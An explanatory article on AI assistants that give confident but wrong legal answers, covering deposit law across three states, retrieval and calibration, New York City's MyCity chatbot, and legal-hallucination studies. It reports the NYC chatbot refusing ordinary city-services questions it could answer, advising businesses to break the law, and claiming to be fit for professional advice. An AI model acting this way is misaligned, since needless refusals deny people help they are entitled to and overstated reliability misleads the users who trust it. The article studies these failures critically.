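# AI assistants that give confident but wrong legal guidance

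## What a correct legal answer depends on

An AI assistant answers questions in conversation using a language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants. Others do a single job, such as the chatbot that New York City ran for business owners from 2023 to 2026. People ask assistants about rent, wages, benefits, custody and court deadlines, often because they have no lawyer to ask. Some of the answers are wrong, and these can read exactly like correct ones.

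The answer to "How long may my landlord keep my deposit?" depends on the place, the date and sometimes the type of home. The place matters most, but a person who asks about a deposit may not think to mention it. Lawyers call the country, state, city or court system whose rules govern a question the jurisdiction.

### The layers of law

The federal Constitution is the highest law in the United States. Below it are the statutes Congress passes and the regulations federal agencies write under powers those statutes give them. Each state has the same arrangement, with its own constitution, legislature and agencies, and the counties and cities below it pass ordinances. Courts decide what any of these laws means when people read it differently, and where no statute covers a matter, the courts' earlier decisions are the rule (lawyers call this common law).

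When two layers conflict, the higher one generally wins: valid federal law overrides contrary state law, and a state can usually override its cities. Often the layers don't conflict, because the lower one covers something the higher one leaves open. Chapter 92 of the Texas *Property Code*, which governs residential tenancies, has examples of both. Larger landlords must give tenants an emergency phone number that is answered day and night, but an older city ordinance on the same subject remains in force if it conforms to the state rule. A tenant who arranges repairs under the state's procedure must hire a contractor with a city licence if the city requires one. The Texas Legislature kept that condition when it revised the procedure in 2025 through *H.B. No. 2037*. For the landlord's own duty to repair, however, the legislature replaced the older common law with the statute.

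The answer also depends on the lease, but the law can override its terms. A Texas landlord can require advance notice of moving out as a condition of refunding a deposit, but only if the lease states that condition in underlined or conspicuous bold print. In New York, a clause that waives the tenant's statutory deposit rights is void. An assistant that treats the lease's terms as final can therefore give a wrong answer even if it reads them correctly.

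The text of a statute also doesn't always determine how a court will apply it. In a law review article on the Texas deposit rules, Harmel (2015) points to a 1976 appeals court decision, *Holmes v. Canlen Management Corp.*, whose holding seems to go against the wording of the statute at the time.

Rules also begin and end on set dates. California bills that the governor signed in 2025 took effect on January 1, 2026 unless the bill provided otherwise, according to the advocacy group Western Center on Law & Poverty (2025). One exception, a ban on unsolicited offers for homes in certain fire-hit parts of Los Angeles, began on November 13, 2025 and lapses on January 1, 2027 (California Department of Real Estate, *Real Estate-Related 2025 End-of-Year Chaptered Bill Summaries*, 2026). An answer about that ban can be correct in December 2026 and out of date a month later.

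### One question in three states

Suppose a tenant moved out 21 days ago, has heard nothing since, and asks an assistant how long the landlord may keep the deposit. The table gives the rule in three states, based on the California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, the New York State Senate's text of the statute *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*, and the Texas code.

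| State | Deadline after move-out | Provision | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 21 calendar days | Civil Code § 1950.5 | If repairs run late for a good reason, the landlord may deduct a good-faith estimate, then send receipts within 14 days of finishing the work |
| New York | 14 days | General Obligations Law § 7-108(1-a)(e) | Rent-controlled homes and several kinds of housing for older people fall outside the rule; rent-stabilized homes have their own section, § 7-107 |
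| Texas | 30 days | Property Code § 92.103(a) | The landlord has no duty to refund until the tenant supplies a forwarding address in writing (§ 92.107) |

An assistant might tell a tenant, "Your landlord has 21 days after you move out to return the deposit or send you an itemized list of deductions." This is a good short answer in California, where a tenant who moved out 21 days ago can tell from it that the landlord's time runs out today.

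In New York, the same sentence overstates the landlord's deadline by a week. A landlord who misses the 14-day deadline forfeits any right to keep part of the deposit. A tenant who believes the sentence and receives a list of deductions on day 18 will accept charges that the landlord can no longer make. The New York Appellate Digest (2024) reports a decision that applied the 14-day rule to a landlord whose statement came six days late.

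In Texas the landlord has 30 days to return the deposit, not the 21 given in the sentence. The sentence also omits that the tenant must give the landlord a forwarding address in writing. Until then the landlord does not have to pay, although the tenant keeps the right to the money. Once the landlord has the address, Texas law presumes bad faith if the landlord has neither returned the deposit nor itemized the deductions by the thirtieth day. A landlord who keeps a deposit in bad faith owes $100 plus three times the amount wrongly withheld and the tenant's legal fees.

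For the New Yorker and the Texan, the sentence is a wrong-jurisdiction answer, one that correctly states the rules of a place other than the user's. It has the same grammar and tone as the version the Californian reads.

Even within one state, the correct answer can depend on the type of home and the date of the lease. New York has two systems that limit rent increases, rent control and rent stabilization, and until late 2025 the 14-day rule covered homes in neither. *Security Deposit Return Requirements Expanded to Cover Rent-Regulated Tenants* (O'Toole, 2025) reports that on October 16, 2025, Governor Hochul signed an act extending the rule to these homes. *New Laws Taking Effect* (New York State Assembly, 2025) gives its effective date as November 15. But the act itself, *An Act to amend the general obligations law* (New York State Senate, 2025), applies only to leases made or renewed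 on or after that date. Suppose two neighbours in a rent-stabilized building both move out in December 2026. The 14-day rule covers the one who renewed a year earlier, but not the one still on a two-year lease from the summer of 2025. An assistant that quotes the current statute word for word would give that second tenant the wrong rule.

Specialists can get this wrong too. O'Toole, a lawyer, wrote that the same provisions now apply to rent-controlled and rent-stabilized tenants. But the new section, in the New York State Senate's *Deposits made by tenants of rent stabilized dwelling units* (2025), covers only homes under the city's rent stabilization law of 1969 or the emergency tenant protection act of 1974. § 7-108 still excludes rent-controlled homes from its 14-day rule.

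The other two states changed details in the same year but kept their deadlines. In Texas, H.B. 2037 allows tenants and landlords who have already exchanged e-mails to send deposit notices by e-mail, including the tenant's forwarding address. It applies to leases made or renewed from September 1, 2025, and the earlier law still governs older ones. CalMatters' *AB 414* (2025) summarizes a California bill that requires landlords who took the rent or the deposit electronically to return the deposit electronically too, unless landlord and tenant agree in writing on another method.

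Even when a rule stays the same, its citation can change. An older copy of § 1950.5 on the Santa Clara County Superior Court's website has the 21-day deadline in subdivision (g). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 414 (Pellerin)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, places it in subdivision (h) when listing existing law and in (g) a few pages later. An assistant that cites (g) may have the right number of days but an outdated reference. This is a much smaller error than using the wrong state's law, but it could still confuse a tenant writing a demand letter.

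### How an assistant arrives at an answer

An assistant can answer from memory alone, meaning from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a text. The model writes an answer by computing probabilities for the next piece, picking one, adding it to the reply and repeating. After the words "your landlord has", the numbers 14, 21 and 30 are all plausible, since web pages about deposits contain all three. If the user hasn't named a state, 21 may get the highest probability merely because the training text contained more about California. The model never opens the statute during this process, and its weights don't reflect changes to the law made after training ended.

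Developers also train models to write clear and helpful replies, which improves the wording of false answers as well as true ones. A human adviser who is unsure of a deadline may hesitate or look it up, and clients learn to recognize hesitation as a sign of doubt. A model can write "21 days" in the same tone whether it gave that figure nearly all of the probability or only slightly more than the alternatives.

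The other route is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and the model writes its reply from them. Retrieval can bring in law that is newer than the training data, and it gives the user something to check. It also makes the answer depend on what the search finds.

GetDepositBack's *New York Tenant Rights* lists the landlord's deadline for returning a deposit as 14 days in New York City and 30 days in the rest of the state. The statute sets 14 days for the whole state. Yet the page is well organized, cites the correct section and links to the official text. An assistant that retrieved the page and summarized it faithfully would give a tenant in Buffalo the wrong deadline and cite a source for it.

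A reliable source can also mislead if the model receives only part of it. Retrieval systems commonly split long documents into short passages. The 30-day Texas deadline is in § 92.103, and the forwarding-address condition is in § 92.107. Section 92.103 opens with a cross-reference to § 92.107, but a system that retrieves only § 92.103 gives the model the deadline without the condition.

### Confidence and calibration

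A stated probability might indicate how accurate an answer is, even if the wording does not. Some systems have the model report how sure it is, and others calculate a figure from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it chose. Either figure is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 deposit questions from around the country. On 50 of them it reports 90 percent confidence and gets 45 right. On the other 50 it reports 60 percent confidence and gets 30 right. The assistant is perfectly calibrated on this sample, even though 25 of its answers are wrong, because its accuracy in each group matches the confidence it reported. Users can also tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, since 20 of the 25 errors are in the low-confidence group.

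A second assistant also gets 75 percent of its answers right but reports 95 percent confidence every time, so it is overconfident by 20 points. A third gets 75 percent right and reports 75 percent confidence on every question. It is well calibrated in the strict sense, but its confidence figure is nearly useless to a tenant, who cannot tell from it which answers to check. A confidence figure therefore has to match the assistant's accuracy on average and be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

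### Alternatives to a flat answer

An assistant can abstain, which means giving no answer because its knowledge or evidence is insufficient. If it has no reliable text for the tenant's state, for example, it might respond to the deposit question by saying that it cannot confirm the deadline and directing the tenant to the state courts' self-help pages. But an assistant that abstains whenever it has any doubt will turn away many people whom it could have answered correctly.

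Sometimes an assistant has all three deadlines right, but the question leaves out the tenant's location. The assistant should then ask which state the home is in before answering. For New York, it would also need to ask whether the home is rent-stabilized and when the current lease began. Asking doesn't help if the model has the Texas rule wrong, because it will still give a tenant in Houston the wrong deadline.

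A scope statement gives the jurisdiction and date an answer applies to, such as "This is the California rule as of December 2026." A Texan can then see that the answer doesn't apply to them. Scope statements also let an assistant answer without first asking where the user is, by giving deadlines of 14 days for New York, 21 for California and 30 for Texas, each with its main condition. An answer with a scope statement can still be wrong, as on GetDepositBack's page, which specifies where each deadline applies but gives the wrong one for upstate New York. Even so, a reader who knows the place and date can look up the rule.

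A disclaimer is a general warning, such as "this is not legal advice", that stays the same whatever the answer. That phrase relies on a legal distinction between information and advice. It may remind a tenant to be careful, but an assistant can give tenants in Los Angeles, Albany and Houston the same disclaimer and the same deadline of 21 days, and the deadline will be right only for the tenant in Los Angeles.

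## New York City's business chatbot, 2023 to 2026

New York City's chatbot for business owners carried a disclaimer too, and the city strengthened it after reporters found the chatbot advising people to break the law. The chatbot got basic rules on housing, wages and payment wrong, even though it had advantages over a general assistant. Its users were asking about one city, so the jurisdiction was seldom in doubt, and the city had chosen official web pages for it to answer from.

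### The launch

Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot on October 16, 2023, along with a plan for using AI across city government. It was a pilot on the business site of MyCity, a portal the city intended to offer all its services in one place. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service.

In its press release for the launch, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages and articles. The topics included compliance with codes and regulations and ways to avoid violations and fines, so the city expected legal questions from the beginning. Our Time Press' *Mayor Adams Launches Artificial Intelligence to Improve City Services* quotes Adams as saying the city would not let people go "outside the span of what we know is accurate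 information".

By choosing the pages, the city controlled what the model would read, but the model could still write something that none of them supported.

### What the chatbot got wrong

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, tested the chatbot about five months after the launch by asking questions a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. It published the results with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented, on March 29, 2024, as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*. The first three rows of the table come from these tests. The fourth comes from Allen's Reuters story the following week, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. The provision on vouchers appears in the National Apartment Association's *Fair Housing*, and the one on tips in Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses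 to steal tips from workers* (2024).

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Law in spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes. City Administrative Code § 8-107(5) bars discrimination by lawful source of income, which includes Section 8 vouchers. There is an exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No. State Labor Law § 196-d bars employers from demanding or accepting any part of them |
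| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No. A law the city council passed in 2020 requires businesses to accept it |
| What is the minimum wage in the city? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour |

Section 8 is a federal programme that pays most of the rent for some low-income tenants. About 123,000 households in the city use it (Brand, 2026, *New York's highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters*), and the city has banned discrimination against them since 2008. A landlord who followed the chatbot's answer could have illegally turned away any of these households.

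The state has its own ban, in Executive Law § 296(5)(a)(1). Pospis Law's *New York's "Source of Income" Housing Discrimination Law Held Facialy Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that an appeals court struck it down on March 5. The landlord in that case, which began in Ithaca, had argued that the inspections Section 8 requires amount to warrantless searches. By August, landlords were also challenging the city's rules, according to City Limits' *Landlords Aim To Further Dent Protections for Housing Voucher Holders* (2026). On November 23 the state's highest court reversed the March decision and upheld the ban. An assistant that retrieved only the March decision would now give an Ithaca landlord the wrong rule.

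The tips answer may sound plausible to an owner who has heard of the tip credit, which, according to Mondaq, lets some hospitality employers pay service workers an hourly wage below the minimum. Even with the credit, § 196-d bars employers from taking workers' tips.

The chatbot's minimum wage answer of $15 an hour was correct at launch but went out of date less than three months later, when the minimum rose at the start of 2024. An employer who relied on it after that would have underpaid a full-time worker by $40 a week. The minimum has since risen to $17.

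The chatbot made many other errors, involving city, state and federal law. Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, tried it after hearing of The Markup's results. It told her that a landlord could lock out a tenant and that there was no limit on rent. But a landlord cannot lock out someone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and many of the city's apartments are rent-stabilized. The chatbot also suggested that funeral homes could conceal their prices, which the Federal Trade Commission forbids. *New York City's AI chatbot*, an Associated Press story (Offenhartz, 2024), reported that the chatbot also said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites in it.

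These tests can't establish an error rate, because the reporters chose the questions and wrote mostly about the failures. But the reporters got illegal advice by asking ordinary questions without trick wording.

### One question, ten people

The chatbot sometimes gave different answers to the same question. At one point it correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, but when ten members of The Markup's staff asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not have to. It also correctly told Quartz that landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, after telling The Markup that they did not.

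Some variation is normal when a model picks each word from a range of probable ones. Ten wrong answers out of ten mean that the wrong answer was the usual one, but the sample is too small to show how often the chatbot gave it. If the chatbot answered correctly a quarter of the time, and each reply was independent of the others, all ten people would still get the wrong answer in about 6 percent of such tests.

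This makes asking again a poor check for a landlord. One who asked twice, or had a business partner ask, would probably have seen the same wrong answer both times and might have taken the agreement as confirmation. A single test before a chatbot's release can also miss the error, because a city employee who tried the voucher question once and happened to get the correct reply would have had no reason to look further.

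### A real page and a false conclusion

Boing Boing reproduces the chatbot's answer about tips in full. The chatbot first tells the employer that taking a cut is allowed. It then cites the city's page on payroll and tip reporting, saying that employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to the employer, who must report them in turn. "Therefore," it concludes, the employer may take a portion. The answer ends by referring the reader to the same page.

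The two rules concern reporting, but the question was about who may keep the money. The answer follows from them only if an employer who has to report a sum may also keep some of it. Employers report wages too, and nobody infers that they may keep part of those. The answer omits § 196-d, the rule that settles the question.

The chatbot linked to a genuine city page about tips but drew a wrong conclusion, whereas GetDepositBack's page on New York deposits was itself wrong. To catch the mistake, a business owner who clicked the link would have had to notice that the page didn't cover whether an employer can take a share of tips. That is hard for someone who doesn't already know the rule, particularly if the page gives the $20 threshold just as the chatbot described it.

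### What caused the errors

Little is publicly known about why the chatbot gave wrong answers. The city told visitors that the chatbot used information from the Department of Small Business Services, and Microsoft told the Associated Press that it was working with the city to keep answers "grounded on the city's official documentation". Microsoft declined to answer The Markup's questions about its role. Neither Microsoft nor City Hall responded when Reuters asked what was causing the errors.

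The rest is inference from the chatbot's answers. Zhou Yu, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the property site Brick Underground that chatbots have two common faults. The system may fail to match a question to the right content, or the model may generate something inaccurate. Both faults would be consistent with the chatbot's answer about tips. A search for "tips" could easily have found a page on tip reporting and missed the rule on who keeps tips, and the model could then have generated its own answer.

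The answer about cash may have a similar explanation. The chatbot said that a restaurant could refuse cash and added that no city regulation required businesses to accept it. If the search had returned no page on the subject, the evidence would have supported only a reply such as "I found nothing about this." The model may also have answered from memory without using any page. The old minimum wage could have come from a city page that nobody had updated or from training data that predated the increase. Telling these causes apart would require the passages that the software retrieved for each question.

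Updating the city's pages would fix the chatbot's wage answer if an outdated page caused the error, but it would not prevent errors the model makes when working from correct pages.

### The city's defence

Adams kept the chatbot online. On April 2, 2024, four days after the investigation appeared, the mayor admitted that it was "wrong in some areas" but argued that new technology has to go into "the real environment to iron out the kinks". Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared it to the map service MapQuest, which made mistakes in its early days and then improved. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

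The mayor was right that developers can't foresee every question, and publicity did bring corrections. The chatbot answered some of The Markup's questions better when Entrepreneur tried it that Friday, but it still gave the minimum wage as $15.

Users can only report errors that they recognize. An employer who asks about tips because they don't know the rule may learn that the answer was wrong only when a worker complains, after the worker has already lost money. Some owners did notice problems, including one who alerted Andrew Rigie, head of the NYC Hospitality Alliance, which represents restaurants and bars. But reporters and lawyers, who could check the answers against the law, found most of the errors on record. The city could have hired people like them to do this before the launch.

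In a panel discussion that March, Kevin D. Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had described the risk by citing an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*.

### A disclaimer on an official website

Before the investigation, the chatbot's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", with a small note that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". Within days of the story, the city changed the page to describe the chatbot more prominently as a beta product, still in testing, and to warn that responses could be inaccurate or incomplete. The city also told users to double-check answers through the links provided and not to treat them as "legal or professional advice".

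It is hard to see how a business owner could have followed that last instruction and still used the chatbot as the city intended. The city promoted it for questions about regulations and fines, and an owner who asks whether a restaurant may refuse cash wants to know what the law allows. Rigie told Reuters that having to confirm an answer with a lawyer "defeats the purpose".

The advice to check the links was more practical, since visitors could have used the chatbot to find the right city page. But The Markup found that answers often came without links, and the link in the tips answer led to a page that didn't settle the question. The chatbot also contradicted the warning that was on the page that day. When a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it replied that it was.

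The city's name probably weakened the warning further. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that people give government "a different level of trust". Neither the city's name nor the warning helped visitors tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A date on the minimum wage figure would have been more useful. If the chatbot had written "$15 an hour, as of 2023", a reader in April 2024 would have had a reason to look for a newer figure.

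The warning may still have led some owners to call a lawyer, and The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on a wrong answer. But such a warning works best when answers are easy to check, which was often not the case on this site.

### Fewer answers, and an audit

The city also seems to have limited which questions the chatbot would answer. By April 11, 2024, it was telling Brick Underground that it didn't know whether landlords had to accept vouchers. This was safer than its earlier answer of no, but it still didn't tell landlords the rule. In March 2025 the city added content to the chatbot from 311, its general information service.

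On December 30, 2025, the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, published an audit of MyCity titled *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*. The auditors found that the chatbot now refused questions it should have answered. In one set of 48 such questions, it failed to answer 23 about government services and programmes. It turned away questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, replying that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics, even though all three are city government topics.

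The refusals depended partly on wording and chance. When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line, the chatbot declined to answer the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. It responded differently to "NYC" and "nyc", and a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed but worked with "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language. Declining to answer is useful when a chatbot lacks the knowledge, but this one also declined questions that it answered when asked again.

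The Office of Technology and Innovation, the agency that ran MyCity, replied that the chatbot was more than 95 percent accurate. The auditors objected that the agency had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. Based on questions asked, accuracy for August 2025 ranged from 84.8 to 92.7 percent. The agency had also left out responses it classed as "Room for Improvement".

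The auditors and the agency also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the replies. Fifty of those ratings, or 71 percent, were negative. The agency put negative feedback at around 2.25 percent of all responses. Fifty out of 2,200 is about 2.3 percent, so both sides may have been describing the same complaints. The auditors pointed out that the agency was counting everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Their own figure covers only the 3 percent of replies that were rated, and unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating. Neither figure measures accuracy, and the agency's accuracy rate mixes legal questions with ones about trash schedules and summer camps.

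The auditors recommended structured red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. The Markup's ten-person test was a small example. The agency said it already did this kind of testing and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which the auditors found not detailed enough to assess. According to the New York City Comptroller's summary of the audit, *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation* (2025), the agency disagreed with all seven recommendations and chose to make no changes. More than two years after the chatbot's launch, officials also told the auditors that they had no plans to move it out of beta.

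### Removal

The chatbot closed under the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani. At a press conference in early 2026 about a $12 billion budget gap, Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* puts the reported cost of building its foundations alone at nearly $600,000 and notes that the maintenance cost was unclear. The auditors put spending on MyCity as a whole at more than $100 million. A spokesperson said that a member of the mayor's transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving.

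By February 4, 2026, the city had taken the chatbot down. The city posted a notice on the chatbot's page that the beta test had ended and directed visitors to its main website.

Los Angeles had taken a more cautious approach. In 2017, Microsoft helped the city develop a chatbot that could answer hundreds of questions. Ted Ross, the city's chief information officer, told the Associated Press in 2024 that Los Angeles closely curated the content its chatbots used and that they did not rely on large language models. Such a system covers fewer questions, but staff can read its content before the public does, and it doesn't draw new legal conclusions from unrelated pages. Staff would still need to keep it up to date. A curated answer giving the minimum wage as $15 would also have become outdated in January 2024, although an employee could have corrected it by editing one line.

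## Kinds of legal error and how often they occur

The New York chatbot gave wrong answers about both the minimum wage and tips. Its wage figure had been right a few months earlier, while its answer about tips cited a city page that didn't support it. A careful user would need a different check to catch each error. Published error rates range from about 1 percent to 88 percent, partly because researchers differ in which kinds of error they count.

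### Five kinds of error

American lawyers cite a court decision by the names of the parties, followed by the volume, series and page where it appears in print. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 in the second series of the Federal Reporter. A fabricated citation refers to a case or provision that does not exist, or joins the name of one case to the number of another. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives examples of both. A plaintiff without a lawyer in a Nevada federal court cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. Another citation pairs *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with 995 F.2d 348, the number of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Anyone with the right database can catch this kind of error by looking up the number.

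A citation to a real source that does not support the answer takes more work to catch than an invented one. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found many of these in research tools sold to lawyers. Westlaw's tool cited the California case *Doo v. Packwood* to show that a ban on running a grocery store in a building could be unenforceable. The trial judge had ruled that way, but the appeals court reversed the ruling, so the case supports the opposite conclusion. To catch the error, a reader has to open the decision and read far enough to learn which side won.

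An outdated rule was correct until a court or legislature changed it. Lexis+ AI, a rival tool, gave a rule on when police may search a car for a driver's identification, relying on a California decision called *Arturo D.* It cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is the case that overruled *Arturo D.*

An answer that leaves out an exception may still state only true things. For example, an answer might give the 30-day Texas deadline for returning a security deposit but omit the condition that the tenant provide a forwarding address, and checking the number won't reveal the error.

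An assistant can also state the whole rule and then apply it wrongly. Suppose a tenant in California moved out on Monday, November 2, 2026. The landlord has 21 calendar days to return any security deposit owed, so the deadline is November 23. An assistant might quote the rule correctly but count only weekdays and give the deadline as December 1. People usually ask about their own situation, so many answers require applying a rule to facts, and the user can't look up the result in a statute.

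One answer can contain several of these errors. The answer that relied on *Arturo D.* was outdated, and it also misread *Lopez*.

### Correct but unsupported, supported but wrong

Magesh and colleagues scored answers on correctness and on groundedness, meaning whether the cited sources support what the answer claims. Their example is the question of whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The correct answer is yes, because the Supreme Court established the right in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015. A yes that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case about police warnings to suspects, is correct but misgrounded, while a yes with no citation is correct but ungrounded.

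A model that uses retrieval can draw on both its training and the documents it receives, so it can give a correct answer but cite a source that doesn't support it. Demir and Canbaz (2026) found an example in *When Citations Mislead?*, which tested whether models could check claims against New York court decisions. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600(2)(a). The claim names that offence correctly, but the decision doesn't give the name, and models frequently marked the claim as supported anyway. A lawyer might forgive this error because the added detail is correct, but a model that fills gaps from its training will also do so when what it learned is wrong, and the reader will see the same citation in both cases.

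The opposite error occurs when an answer follows its source faithfully but the source is mistaken or out of date, as with GetDepositBack's page on New York deposits. Even a professional database can produce this error. When asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court discarded in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. *Reynolds* does describe the test, so a user who followed the link would have found the answer confirmed.

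Computer scientists generally call an answer grounded if it follows the documents the model received, whatever their quality. Magesh and colleagues also require the documents to be good legal authority in the relevant jurisdiction. If a model faithfully summarizes a Texas case for someone in Ohio, its answer is grounded only in the first sense.

### Models answering from memory

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, made the first systematic count of legal hallucinations, which are statements that don't match the law in force. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all now several generations old. The models relied on memory to answer questions about samples of up to 5,000 decisions from each level of the federal courts: the district courts (where most cases begin), the courts of appeals above them, and the Supreme Court.

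The easiest of the 14 tasks included saying whether a case existed, which court decided it and who wrote the opinion. Harder ones included saying whether the court had affirmed or reversed a lower court's decision, and naming an earlier case that the opinion cited. The hardest included stating the central holding, which is the legal point that a decision settles.

For nine of the tasks, the researchers could compare the answers with existing records. On these GPT-4 was wrong 58 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 69 percent, PaLM 2 72 percent and Llama 2 88 percent. (Magesh and colleagues, citing the same work, put the top of the range at 82 percent.)

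No such records existed for the other five tasks, including the central holding. The researchers therefore asked each of these questions twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so this test detects errors, but it misses any mistake the model makes both times. GPT-4's answers about central holdings contradicted each other for 60 percent of Supreme Court cases and 83 percent of appeals court cases, and its true error rates must have been at least that high.

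Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers about central holdings by hand in Westlaw and found that 258 were wrong. The contradiction test had marked only 185 of them as wrong. Where possible, they had picked answers that passed the contradiction test, so the gap may be smaller in the full set.

The pooled rates also combine tasks of very different difficulty. When Dahl and colleagues asked which court had decided a Supreme Court case, GPT-4 was never wrong, because the question included a citation to the U.S. Reports, which contain only Supreme Court decisions. It was wrong 49 percent of the time for appeals court cases, which had 13 possible courts, and 83 percent of the time for district court cases, which had 94. When asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed, which random guessing would get wrong half the time, GPT-4 was wrong on 40 to 45 percent of Supreme Court cases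 and about half of appeals court cases.

Across the tasks combined, the lower the court, the more errors the models made. Among the appeals courts, they did best on those covering California, New York, Pennsylvania and New England, and worse on those in the middle of the country. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which surprised the researchers because lawyers consider it especially influential. These regional differences were small, with average error rates between roughly 68 and 76 percent. A case's prominence made more difference, and errors about Supreme Court cases fell steeply for the most prominent tenth. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases.

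The study's error rates can't be applied to questions about deposits, because it didn't cover state courts or statutes and it asked things few tenants need to know, such as who wrote an opinion. Its results are still discouraging for someone with a rent dispute, who probably needs a recent rule that few people outside the state have written about.

Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises, for example in what year the Supreme Court overruled a case that it had never overruled, or what a judge argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote. PaLM 2 accepted the premise 99 percent of the time, GPT-4 69 percent and GPT-3.5 52 percent. Llama 2 did so only 2 percent of the time, but often because it wrongly replied that the case or the judge did not exist, which the scoring counted as rejecting the premise. A model that denied everything would get a perfect score, so the result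 means little without the model's score on ordinary questions, where Llama 2 was the worst of the four.

The last test, of calibration, compared a model's confidence with how often it was right. The researchers estimated confidence from how consistently the model repeated an answer. The average gap was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2, and all four were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than PaLM 2's or GPT-3.5's did.

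### Research tools for lawyers

Several of the same researchers then tested products that use retrieval. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States, and both had begun selling assistants that answer from their databases. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, searches only guides that the company's lawyers have written.

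In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked each tool 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation, and 70 were about the law in a particular place or a recent change in the law. Thirty were about simple facts of cases, and 22 had false premises. The researchers registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't later choose the ones the tools got wrong. They scored the answers by hand, and to check the scoring, another person rescored 48 answers using only the written instructions and agreed with the original label 85 percent of the time.

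An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source for a claim the source did not support, so this category includes true statements about the law with the wrong citation. The last column of the table leaves incomplete answers out of the total.

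| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave few complete answers, and nearly half of those contained a hallucination.

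Westlaw's high rate is partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. One false statement anywhere made an answer count as hallucinated. But many of Westlaw's errors were basic. It said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, it said the court had recognized players' rights in what they created, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant.

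Westlaw's tool also repeated points from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the statement first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the answer removed the citation that would have led a lawyer to the problem.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had no access to a database. But the comparison may overstate their advantage, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which makes a model less likely to respond that it doesn't know.

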